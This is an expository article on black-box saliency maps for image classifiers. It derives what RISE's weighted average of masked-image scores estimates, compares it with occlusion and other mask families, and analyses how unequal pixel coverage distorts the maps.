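# Turning the Scores of Masked Images into Per-Pixel Importance Maps

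## Masks, scores and importance maps

An image classifier takes an image and returns a number, usually a probability, for each of its classes, such as "goldfish" or "dogsled". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and reading those parameters rarely explains why a particular image got a particular label. One group of explanation methods uses only the network's inputs and outputs. These methods hide parts of the image, run the classifier again, and infer from the changes in the output which parts mattered. The result is an importance map, also called a saliency map, which gives each pixel a number for its importance to the model's output. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the image.

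The idea goes back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). To test whether their network located the object or merely used its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

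Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), replaced the single square with thousands of random patterns. The method treats the classifier as a black box, running it on images without access to its weights, gradients or intermediate results. In one example, a common network, ResNet50, also detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The importance map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep.

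Because a black-box method needs only inputs and outputs, it also works on commercial models whose makers disclose nothing. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, count this as a strength of such methods for models that analyze tissue slides. But they note that the methods need thousands of model runs per slide and that blanked-out tissue no longer looks like tissue.

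### Notation

Let $I$ be an image and $x$ one of its pixels. A mask $M$ is an array the size of the image with values from 0 (pixel hidden) to 1 (pixel visible). Applying the mask multiplies each pixel's colour by the mask value there, so a value of 0.5 halves the pixel's brightness. The product, written $I \odot M$, is the masked image.

With $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the score of mask $i$ is

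$$f_i = f(I \odot M_i),$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the class under explanation. Each class has its own map. The same masked images serve for all of them, since one run of the classifier returns a number for every class.

The simplest way to turn scores into a map is the raw sum,

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, M_i(x).$$

*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each mask as a "pixel team" and the score as the team's result. Each pixel is credited with the total of its teams' results. Pixels that the model relies on should be on high-scoring teams. However, a pixel that is on more teams also gets a higher total, whether or not it matters, and the later corrections address this fault.

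### How RISE makes its masks

RISE builds each mask from a small grid of random zeros and ones. The steps below use the settings of Petsiuk and colleagues, a grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

1. Set each of the 49 cells to 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others, and to 0 otherwise. They took $p = 0.5$, so on average half the cells are on.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. Cells are 224/7 = 32 pixels wide, and the enlarged grid measures (7 + 1) × 32 = 256 pixels on each side, one cell more than the image needs.
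3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The spare cell in step 2 makes room for the shift in step 3. Without the shift, the borders between cells would fall in the same places in every mask.

After step 2 the mask is no longer binary, because its hard edges have become ramps that partly dim the pixels near the border of a visible cell. The interpolation weights add up to 1, so the expected mask value at every pixel is still $p$, although the average over any finite set of masks varies somewhat between pixels.

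Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for starting from a coarse grid instead of switching each pixel on or off separately. First, small changes in pixel values can greatly alter a network's output in ways that have little to do with the content of the image, and masking pixels independently would introduce such changes across the whole image. Second, a larger space of masks takes more samples to estimate an average well. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and therefore $2^{50176}$ possible binary masks, while a 7 by 7 grid allows $2^{49}$ patterns, about 563 trillion. That is still far more than the 4,000 or 8,000 masks they drew, but neighbouring pixels now appear and disappear together, so each score carries information about a whole region.

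In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis that varied RISE's settings, Sakowicz (2022) found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells on a side produce maps that settle quickly but stay coarse. Grids with more than 12 cells on a side gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Small cells also make a mask less likely to show a whole feature, such as a face. Practice remains close to RISE's original settings. For example, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses an 8 by 8 grid and 4,000 masks.

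### Other families of masks

A sliding window hides one square of the image at a time, and the drop in score is usually assigned to the hidden square. Petsiuk and colleagues ran this method for comparison with a 64 by 64 square moved in steps of 8 pixels, which makes 441 positions if the square stays inside the image. The result is easy to interpret, but the square has a fixed size, and hiding it may barely change the score when the object is much larger than the square or appears twice.

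Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method LIME (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) takes its mask shapes from the image itself by dividing it into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of the patches and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are still visible. Every pixel in a patch gets the same importance, so the segmentation determines in advance which regions can receive a value. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies how LIME's results depend on the segmentation in images of documents. Sakowicz kept RISE's random sampling but replaced the square cells with irregular polygons.

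Another family of methods takes its masks from inside the network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes feature maps, which are coarse grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask. Xie and colleagues adapted this to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. The numbers at one position in the list, taken across all patches, form a feature map. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, produces 768 of these maps. Many are nearly identical, and averaging similar ones together leaves about 63 masks per image.

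Because masks of this kind tend to follow the outlines of objects in the image, a few dozen can replace thousands of random ones. But making them requires access to the model's internals, so the method no longer treats the model as a black box. The masks also resemble one another and therefore tend to show the same pixels repeatedly.

Other methods search for a single best mask, so they have no set of scores to combine. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes the search for a smooth mask that suppresses the prediction as much as possible.

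### When the fill affects the score

A CNN needs a full rectangle of pixels, so the hidden area of a masked image must still contain some pixel values, called the fill. Multiplying the original pixels by zero makes the fill black. Images are usually preprocessed to shift their colours into the range the network expects. If the program applies the mask after this step, the fill is whatever colour preprocessing turns into zero, as *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out. For many networks that colour is a mid-grey.

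The network processes the fill in the masked regions along with the visible pixels, so the score reflects both. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of photographs and found that ResNet50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, its predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. Vision transformers avoided most of the problem because the hidden patches could be dropped from the input altogether. The problem also occurs with audio. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested several fills on a sound classifier and found that each produced a different profile of classes, even when it replaced the entire recording.

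Vision transformers can also give misleading scores when the masking does use black pixels. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the model gave a photograph of a goldfish a goldfish probability of 0.998. One mask hid the fish and kept the background, which should have lowered the score sharply, but it was still 0.973. The blacked-out area had the outline of a fish, which was apparently enough to keep the score high. When they added random noise to the hidden area, the score fell to 0.005.

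They built the remedy into the score itself. In place of $f_i$ they use

$$s_i = f(I \odot M_i + \varepsilon_i) + \big[f(I) - f(I + \varepsilon_i)\big], \qquad \varepsilon_i = (1 - M_i)\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is an array of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The factor $1 - M_i$ puts the noise mainly where the mask hides the image. The term in brackets is the amount by which the same noise lowers the score of the unmasked image, and adding it back keeps the mask from taking the blame for damage that the noise did. For the mask that hid the fish, the noise alone brought the full image down to 0.991, so the adjusted score is 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012. A second mask, which left the fish visible, scored 0.994 before adjustment and 0.981 + (0.998 − 0.986) = 0.993 after it.

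The formula assumes that noise lowers the score as much on the full image as on the masked one, which isn't guaranteed, and the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It also takes two model runs per mask, while the plain score takes one. Noise is still a fill, but it breaks up the flat silhouette that caused the problem here.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes RISE+, which multiplies each masked image's score by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how natural the image looks. The same step combines either plain or adjusted scores into a map, so $f_i$ can stand for either.

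### Displaying and judging a map

Importance values have no natural unit. For display, software usually rescales them so that the lowest pixel becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$S_{\text{display}}(x) = \frac{S(x) - \min S}{\max S - \min S}.$$

Adding the same constant to every pixel's importance, or multiplying every pixel's importance by the same positive number, doesn't change the picture. Small differences are stretched, so a map whose values run from 0.90 to 0.92 fills the same range of colours as one whose values run from 0.1 to 0.9. A vivid heat map therefore doesn't show that the masks changed the score much.

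To judge whether a map is any good, most studies use two measures from the RISE paper. The deletion score starts from the full image and removes pixels in order of importance, highest first, by setting them to a constant value. If $I_\theta$ is the image with the top fraction $\theta$ of its pixels removed, the deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output,

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(I_\theta)\, d\theta.$$

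A low deletion score is good, because removing pixels that matter should make the output drop early. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in the same order, and again takes the area under the curve. Here a high value is good. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, RISE's maps for ResNet50 scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding window.

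Insertion starts from a blurred image because a classifier may mistake an oval patch restored to a blank canvas for a balloon, and blur makes that less likely. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both measures use only the ranking of the pixels, so a correction that only adds a constant to the whole map cannot change either score.

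Both also depend on the choice of fill. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking by deletion depended heavily on the fill. They proved that this happens even with a linear model. RISE is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero, but other methods have the best score instead when removal means adding uniform noise. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still far from natural. A small lead on one of these measures, with one fill, is therefore weak evidence that a map is better.

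The pointing game compares the map with human annotation. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) count a hit if the most important pixel is within 15 pixels of an object of the class in question, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over classes. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a map's accuracy should be compared with that of always pointing at the middle of the image, which scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with many large objects, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO. The game is also valid only if the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss.

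## What the weighted average of masks estimates

The raw sum gives each pixel the total score of the masks that show it. RISE turns this total into an average. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the score to expect from a random mask that leaves the pixel visible:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(x) = 1\big].$$

Here $M$ is a mask drawn at random, the vertical bar means "given that", and we call this quantity $R$ to distinguish it from the raw sum $S$.

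Any model output that is a single number can serve as $f$. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied the definition to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word given the words before it as the score. For a photograph captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", this produced one map for "horse" and another for "carriage".

### From the definition to the formula

Suppose first that all masks are binary. There are then finitely many possible masks $m$, and the expectation is a sum over them, with each score weighted by the probability of its mask given that $x$ is visible:

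$$R(x) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(x) = 1].$$

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{P[M(x) = 1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m,\ M(x) = 1].$$

The probability inside the sum refers to two events at once: the random mask is $m$, and it shows $x$. If $m$ hides $x$, both cannot happen and the probability is 0. If $m$ shows $x$, the second event adds nothing and the probability is just $P[M = m]$. Multiplying by the mask value $m(x)$, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, covers both:

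$$R(x) = \frac{1}{P[M(x) = 1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(x)\, P[M = m].$$

In this last form, $f(I \odot m)$ is the score of one masked image. The factor $m(x)$ keeps that score if the mask shows pixel $x$ and drops it otherwise, and $P[M = m]$ weights it by the probability of the mask. We divide the sum by the total probability of the masks that show $x$ because only those masks contribute to it. If that total is one half, dividing by one half turns the sum back into an average.

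The mean of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is its probability of being 1, so $P[M(x) = 1] = \mathbb{E}[M(x)]$. When every pixel is visible with the same nominal probability, both equal $p$.

A real image has far too many possible masks for an exact sum. RISE therefore estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing $N$ masks at random and averaging over those:

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, M_i(x) = \frac{S(x)}{pN}.$$

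The factor $P[M = m]$ is no longer needed because likely masks appear more often in the sample. The estimate is the raw sum divided by $pN$, the number of masks expected to show the pixel. With 4,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, that number is 2,000.

Current papers differ on whether to divide by $p$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* does, while *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* divides by $N$ alone. Leaving out $p$ halves every value when $p = 0.5$, but it doesn't change the ranking of the pixels or the displayed heat map. Dividing instead by the share of drawn masks that show each pixel can change both, because that share varies across the image.

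### How far a sample can be trusted

The typical error of a Monte Carlo average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining weather models, reports that maps from independent draws of 32 masks had a mean correlation of about 0.06. With 1,024 masks the correlation was about 0.68, and two runs on the same input still differed visibly. The check covered only nine cases, and weather fields are not photographs, so these figures are more useful as a warning about using too few masks than as a guide to how many an image needs.

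Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on ImageNet, and the deletion score for ResNet50 had a standard deviation of only 0.0005. Each run averages over many images, so errors in individual maps largely cancel, and the score can be more stable than the maps themselves. Petsiuk and colleagues also show failures in which the map highlights the important features but has a noisy background, which they attribute in part to sampling.

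### An exact map for four pixels

A very small image makes it possible to compute $R$ without sampling. Let the image have four pixels, A, B, C and D, and let the model's score be

$$f = 0.80 + 0.15\, M(B).$$

The model's score is 0.80, plus 0.15 if B is visible. The other three pixels have no effect. With $p = 0.5$ and independent pixels, the 16 possible masks are equally likely, and each pixel is visible in 8 of them.

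| Pixel | Masks showing it and B | Masks showing it but not B | Total score | Importance (total ÷ 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.80 = 7.0 | 0.875 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 | 0.95 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 7.0 | 0.875 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 7.0 | 0.875 |

B correctly has the highest value. A, C and D have no effect on the score, but each gets 0.875, the mean score over all 16 masks, instead of zero. The score doesn't depend on whether A is visible, so the expected score given that A is visible equals the overall expected score. Every irrelevant pixel in a RISE map gets the mean score, provided its visibility is independent of that of the pixels that matter. The mean depends on how well the model performs on masked versions of the image.

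Only differences within the map carry information about individual pixels. If the model's constant were 0.10 instead of 0.80, the map would be 0.175, 0.25, 0.175, 0.175. Every value would be 0.70 lower, but B would have the same effect and the heat map would look identical. Ratios also change with the constant. B is 9% higher than the other pixels when the constant is 0.80 and 43% higher when it is 0.10. A value of 0.9 in one image's map therefore cannot be compared with a value of 0.9 in another's. A later correction moves irrelevant pixels to zero.

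The sign of a pixel's importance is also uninformative. Suppose that showing D lowers the score by 0.10, with everything else as in the original example. The map becomes 0.825, 0.90, 0.825, 0.775. D still has a positive importance, and its negative effect appears only as a lower value than the irrelevant pixels have.

The gap between B and the others is 0.075, half of B's actual effect, because the masks that show A also show B half the time. The same reasoning covers any model that adds up separate effects. If the score is a constant $b$ plus an effect $w_j$ for each visible pixel $j$, and pixels are visible independently, then

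$$R(i) = b + p \sum_j w_j + (1 - p)\, w_i.$$

Only the last term differs from pixel to pixel. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) derives the case $p = 0.5$ for models whose inputs are concepts, such as "wheel" or "fur", instead of pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the result that, for a linear model, RISE returns each input's effect, apart from a multiplicative and an additive constant.

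Whether the additive constant does harm depends on how the map is used. *A Holistic Approach* also considers a measure called μFidelity, which removes random groups of inputs and correlates the drop in score with the group's total importance. For linear models, RISE still reaches a perfect correlation of 1, because all the groups have the same size and the constant adds the same amount to each total. If the groups differed in size, the correlation would no longer be perfect. For example, ten irrelevant pixels at 0.875 each have a total importance of 8.75, even though removing all ten doesn't change the score.

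### When pixels are partly visible

The derivation relied on binary masks, but RISE's masks have ramps of intermediate values at the cell borders. Petsiuk and colleagues keep the formula as it is. What it estimates is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M)\, M(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]},$$

a weighted mean of scores in which each mask counts in proportion to how visible it leaves the pixel. A mask that dims $x$ to 30% contributes its score with weight 0.3. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, this equals the mean score given that the pixel is visible only if one ignores the enlarging step.

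The denominator is still $p$. If the grid cells nearest to $x$ have the values $c_k$ and the interpolation weights $a_k$, which add up to 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[M(x)] = \sum_k a_k\, \mathbb{E}[c_k] = p \sum_k a_k = p.$$

For example, a pixel's mask value might be a weighted average of four cells, with weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. These weights sum to 1, so with $p = 0.5$ the expected mask value is 0.5. The random shift changes the weights, but they always sum to 1, so the expected value is still $p$. The documentation of deel-ai's explanation library Xplique accordingly describes its visibility setting, 0.5 by default, as both the share of unmasked pixels and the expected value of the mask.

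The numerator does change. Let B's mask value in the four-pixel model be 0, 0.5 or 1, equally often, and suppose that the effect of B is proportional to its visibility, so that the three scores are 0.80, 0.875 and 0.95. The weighted mean for B is

$$\frac{0 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.875 + 1 \times 0.95}{0 + 0.5 + 1} = 0.925.$$

If the other pixels' visibility is still independent of B's, they remain at 0.875. The gap has shrunk from 0.075 to 0.05 because masks that show B only dimly now contribute to B's average.

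*A Holistic Approach* and *Sparks of Explainability* both overlook this in their accounts of RISE. They draw mask values uniformly from 0 to 1, then define importance as the expected score given that the mask value is exactly 1. Under a literal reading, no sample would ever contain such a mask. This definition gives B an importance of 0.95, but the weighted mean that RISE computes would converge to 0.90.

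A rearrangement shows what the weighted mean responds to, whether the masks are binary or not. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Hence

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f\, M(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]} = \mathbb{E}[f] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, M(x))}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]}.$$

The first term is the background level, which is the same at every pixel. The second is positive at pixels where the score tends to rise as the pixel becomes more visible, and negative where the score tends to fall.

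For a pixel with an additive effect and independent visibility, the covariance is the effect times the variance of the mask value. A binary mask value has variance $p(1 - p)$. Interpolation multiplies this variance by the sum of the squared interpolation weights, which is 1 at the centre of a cell but $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$ at a point where four cells meet. On a fixed grid, a pixel at such a point would stand out only a quarter as much as an equally important pixel at the centre of a cell. RISE's random shift places every pixel at many positions relative to the grid, which evens out most of this difference.

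But neighbouring pixels aren't independent, since they take their mask values from the same cells. An irrelevant pixel next to B is usually visible when B is, so its visibility also rises and falls with the score, and its importance is above the background level. The map is therefore smooth, with importance spreading out from the pixels that cause it. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) explains interpolation by the intuition that a pixel close to an important one is often important itself. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, where objects cover many adjoining pixels, but the smoothness of a RISE map isn't evidence for it, because the masks produce that smoothness.

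### The average compared with hiding one region

Covert and colleagues place RISE in a framework covering 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Three choices specify a method: how it removes a feature, what model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. A feature may be a pixel, an image patch or a column in a data table.

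RISE removes pixels by setting them to zero, examines the prediction for a single image, and summarizes by what the framework calls the "mean when included". Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square, which the framework calls occlusion, belongs with RISE on the first two choices. Its summary is different: the drop in score from hiding one region $r$ alone,

$$f(I) - f(I \text{ without } r).$$

In a shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), Covert and colleagues arrange the methods on a grid by how they remove features and how they summarize the effects. RISE is alone in its column, and Covert and colleagues call it relatively isolated. Most of the other methods that score each feature compare the model's output with and without that feature, while RISE averages the output only over masks that include the pixel.

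In the original four-pixel model, hiding B alone lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, and hiding any other pixel alone changes nothing. Occlusion therefore gives the pixels values of 0, 0.15, 0 and 0, which are easier to read than RISE's 0.875, 0.95, 0.875 and 0.875 but rank the pixels in the same way. Exact occlusion also takes fewer runs of the model, since it needs one per region plus one for the full image, while the exact RISE average needs one for every combination of regions.

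The two summaries differ when pixels interact. Suppose the 0.15 depends on B and C together. In one version of the model it appears if either is visible, and in another only if both are.

| Condition for the extra 0.15 | RISE, B and C | RISE, A and D | Drop when only B, or only C, is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C visible | 0.95 | 0.9125 | 0 |
| B and C both visible | 0.875 | 0.8375 | 0.15 |

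In the first version, occlusion finds no important pixels, because when it hides B or C, the other keeps the score up. Covert and colleagues note that removing features one at a time can give near-zero values to a whole group of features that matters collectively. RISE picks out B and C because some of its masks hide both, which lowers the score.

In the second version, occlusion credits B and C with the full 0.15 each, although the model adds 0.15 only once. RISE again places them 0.0375 above the other pixels, so its heat maps for the two versions are identical after rescaling for display. A viewer could not tell from them whether the model needs both pixels or either one is enough. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases but misses the important pixels in one of them, so neither method can replace the other.

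Covert and colleagues also compared the summaries experimentally, using a model that predicts from 12 facts about a person whether their income exceeds $50,000. They computed explanations for 256 people and measured the distances between the explanations. The mean when included lay far from the other summaries. Much of this may be due to the background level, because their distance measure counts a constant added to every feature as disagreement.

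A test on 100 handwritten digits avoids that problem because it uses only the ranking of the pixels. It measures insertion and deletion by the model's error, so lower scores are better for insertion and higher scores are better for deletion. With zeros as the fill, the mean when included, which is RISE's summary, scored 0.131 on insertion and 9.508 on deletion. Occlusion, which removes pixels one at a time, scored 0.683 and 4.797. The Shapley value, a summary from game theory that averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added, scored 0.134 and 10.286. RISE's summary therefore ranked the pixels nearly as well as the Shapley value and much better than occlusion.

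## How unequal coverage distorts the map

RISE divides the raw sum at every pixel by the same number, $pN$, although the number of masks that show a pixel varies across the image. Dividing by a constant does not correct for the larger sums at pixels shown by more masks.

Xie and colleagues measure the inequality with what they call coverage frequency, the average mask value at a pixel. This pixel coverage is

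$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(x).$$

For binary masks, a pixel's coverage is the share of masks that show it. Xie and colleagues call differences in coverage between pixels "pixel coverage bias". It is clearer to use "coverage bias" only for the resulting distortion, because unequal coverage does not distort the map if the combining step accounts for it.

### Five masks for the four-pixel model

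This example uses the four-pixel model again, with the score $0.80 + 0.15\,M(B)$, and a program that draws only five masks. Each mask is written as four digits, for pixels A, B, C and D in that order, with 1 meaning visible. The last four columns show the score that each mask adds to each pixel.

| Mask | Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – |
| 0110 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | – |
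| 0011 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1010 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 0010 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 | – |
| Raw sum | | 1.75 | 1.90 | 3.35 | 0.80 |
| Pixel coverage | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only B affects the score, but C has the largest raw sum because four of the five masks show it. Dividing the sums by $pN = 2.5$ gives 0.70 for A, 0.76 for B, 1.34 for C and 0.32 for D. The value for C cannot be an average score, since no mask scored above 0.95. After rescaling for display, A is 0.37, B is 0.43, C is 1 and D is 0, so a reader of the heat map would conclude that the model relied on C.

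This is not unusual with so few masks. A given pixel has a 6/32 chance, or about 19%, of being visible in at least four of five masks.

### Splitting the raw sum

Xie and colleagues separate what the scores contribute from what coverage contributes. Let $\mu$ be the mean score over the masks, and let $\beta_i = f_i - \mu$ be the amount by which mask $i$ departs from it. Substituting $f_i = \beta_i + \mu$ into the raw sum gives

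$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu N \rho(x).$$

Since $\mu$ and $N$ are the same for every pixel, the second part is the coverage map multiplied by a constant. Shuffling the scores among the masks would not change it. All the information the scores provide about individual pixels is in the first part.

In the five-mask sample, $\mu = (2 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.80)/5 = 0.86$. The two masks that show B have a deviation of 0.09, and the other three have −0.06.

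| Pixel | Part from score deviations | Part from coverage | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03 | 0.86 × 2 = 1.72 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.86 × 2 = 1.72 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.09 − 3 × 0.06 = −0.09 | 0.86 × 4 = 3.44 | 3.35 |
| D | −0.06 | 0.86 × 1 = 0.86 | 0.80 |

B comes first in the deviation part and C comes last. But the deviation part spans only 0.27 from lowest to highest, while the coverage part spans 2.58, nearly ten times as much, so coverage decides most of the ranking. The deviation part is also imperfect, because A, C and D have different values in it even though none of the three affects the score.

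The deviations add up to zero, so the first part is $N$ times the covariance between the score and the pixel's visibility, computed on the sample. Pixel $x$ therefore outranks pixel $y$ in the raw sum only if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, M(x)) - \mathrm{Cov}(f, M(y)) > \mu\,\big[\rho(y) - \rho(x)\big].$$

For B and C, the left side is 0.036 − (−0.018) = 0.054 and the right side is 0.86 × 0.4 = 0.344. The left side is much smaller, so B ranks below C.

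### Where unequal coverage comes from

Chance alone makes coverage unequal in any finite sample of random masks. With $N$ independent binary masks, the standard deviation of a pixel's coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.071 with 50 masks and 0.008 with 4,000. On a fixed grid of 49 cells, the best-covered cell is typically about 4.5 standard deviations above the worst-covered, a gap of 0.32 with 50 masks and 0.036 with 4,000. RISE's interpolation lowers the standard deviation by about a third away from the image edges and spreads each error over a patch roughly the size of a cell. Coverage noise therefore appears as soft blobs, which are easier than speckle to mistake for parts of an object.

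Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, argue that for this reason RISE always needs many masks, especially when an image has several important regions of different sizes, and that nobody can know in advance how many will be enough. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, met the same problem with masks made from superpixels. Their method, D-CLOSE, explains why a detector found a particular object. It divides the image at five levels of detail, from 150 segments to 2,400, and draws 800 random masks at each level. They found that some pixels appeared much more often than others, "leading to unfair results". To correct for this, they compute a "density map", which is the sum of all the masks.

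Using more masks removes only the unequal coverage that arises by chance. Sliding windows, for example, always cover the middle of an image more often than its edges. With the 64 by 64 square and 8-pixel steps from the earlier comparison with RISE, 64 of the 441 positions cover a pixel well inside the image, 8 cover a pixel halfway along an edge, and one covers a corner. *PAMI* (2023) shows the window and masks everything else. With the same window and step, a raw sum over such masks would favour the centre over the corner by 64 to 1 even if every window had the same score. *PAMI* instead gives each pixel the average score of the windows that contain it. Without a correction like this, a map could do well in the pointing game simply by favouring the centre, where photographers usually place their subjects.

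Randomly placed windows also cover the edges of an image less often than the centre. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes this effect in I-JEPA, a method that trains networks to predict hidden blocks of an image. The blocks measure at least 5 by 6 patches on a 14 by 14 grid. A block of that size has 90 possible positions, of which 30 cover a given patch near the centre and one covers a corner patch. An off-by-one error in I-JEPA's code also kept the blocks from ever reaching the last row or column. RISE avoids such border effects by cutting each mask out of a larger random grid.

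Segments that overlap or leave gaps can cover pixels unequally. Superpixels avoid this by placing each pixel in exactly one patch, so switching the patches on and off independently gives every pixel the same expected coverage. According to *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (2024), Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines objects, may place one pixel in several regions and another in none. If a program uses each region as a mask, a wheel may appear both in its own mask and in the mask of the whole car, while a piece of sky appears in no mask. The sky then gets a raw sum of zero, regardless of how the model being explained uses it.

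Masks taken from feature maps cover the image unevenly because they resemble one another. For ViT-B/16, Xie and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.92 between pairs of masks, averaged over 50,000 images, where 1 means identical apart from overall brightness. This is a strong resemblance, though less extreme than it sounds, because two unrelated masks with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would already have a similarity of 0.75. Merging near-duplicates should help, because a pattern shared by a hundred feature maps then counts only once, but it doesn't make coverage equal. *Score-CAM* weights each feature map by its score, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero, without correcting for coverage.

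Masks of equal size can still cover some patches more often than others. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) derives its masks from a transformer's internal activations. Each mask keeps exactly 98 of the image's 196 patches, so average coverage over the whole image is exactly 0.5. But a patch that ranks high in most of the activation patterns can still appear in most of the masks. Englebert and colleagues call this effect "token frequency bias", after the tokens that represent patches inside a transformer.

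Dividing by mask size doesn't solve the problem either. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2020) divides each mask's contribution by its size, so that background pixels get less credit when a mask scores high merely because it shows a lot of the image. This corrects for the size of each mask, not for how often each pixel is shown, although Xie and colleagues cite the work as an earlier correction for coverage. In the five-mask sample, the formula gives A 0.875, B 0.95, C 2.075 and D 0.40. C's lead over B grows from a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 because the one mask that shows C alone now counts double.

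Some methods make coverage uneven on purpose. To save model runs, Cooper and colleagues start with large overlapping windows. They replace each window in turn with its average colour and add any drop in score to every pixel in the window. They then examine at finer resolution only the regions whose importance so far is at least halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map. At each level, a pixel away from the border lies in up to four windows. A pixel examined at three levels may therefore receive twelve additions, while one examined only at the first level receives at most four. Cooper and colleagues don't divide by these counts, although they criticize RISE for its unevenly distributed masks.

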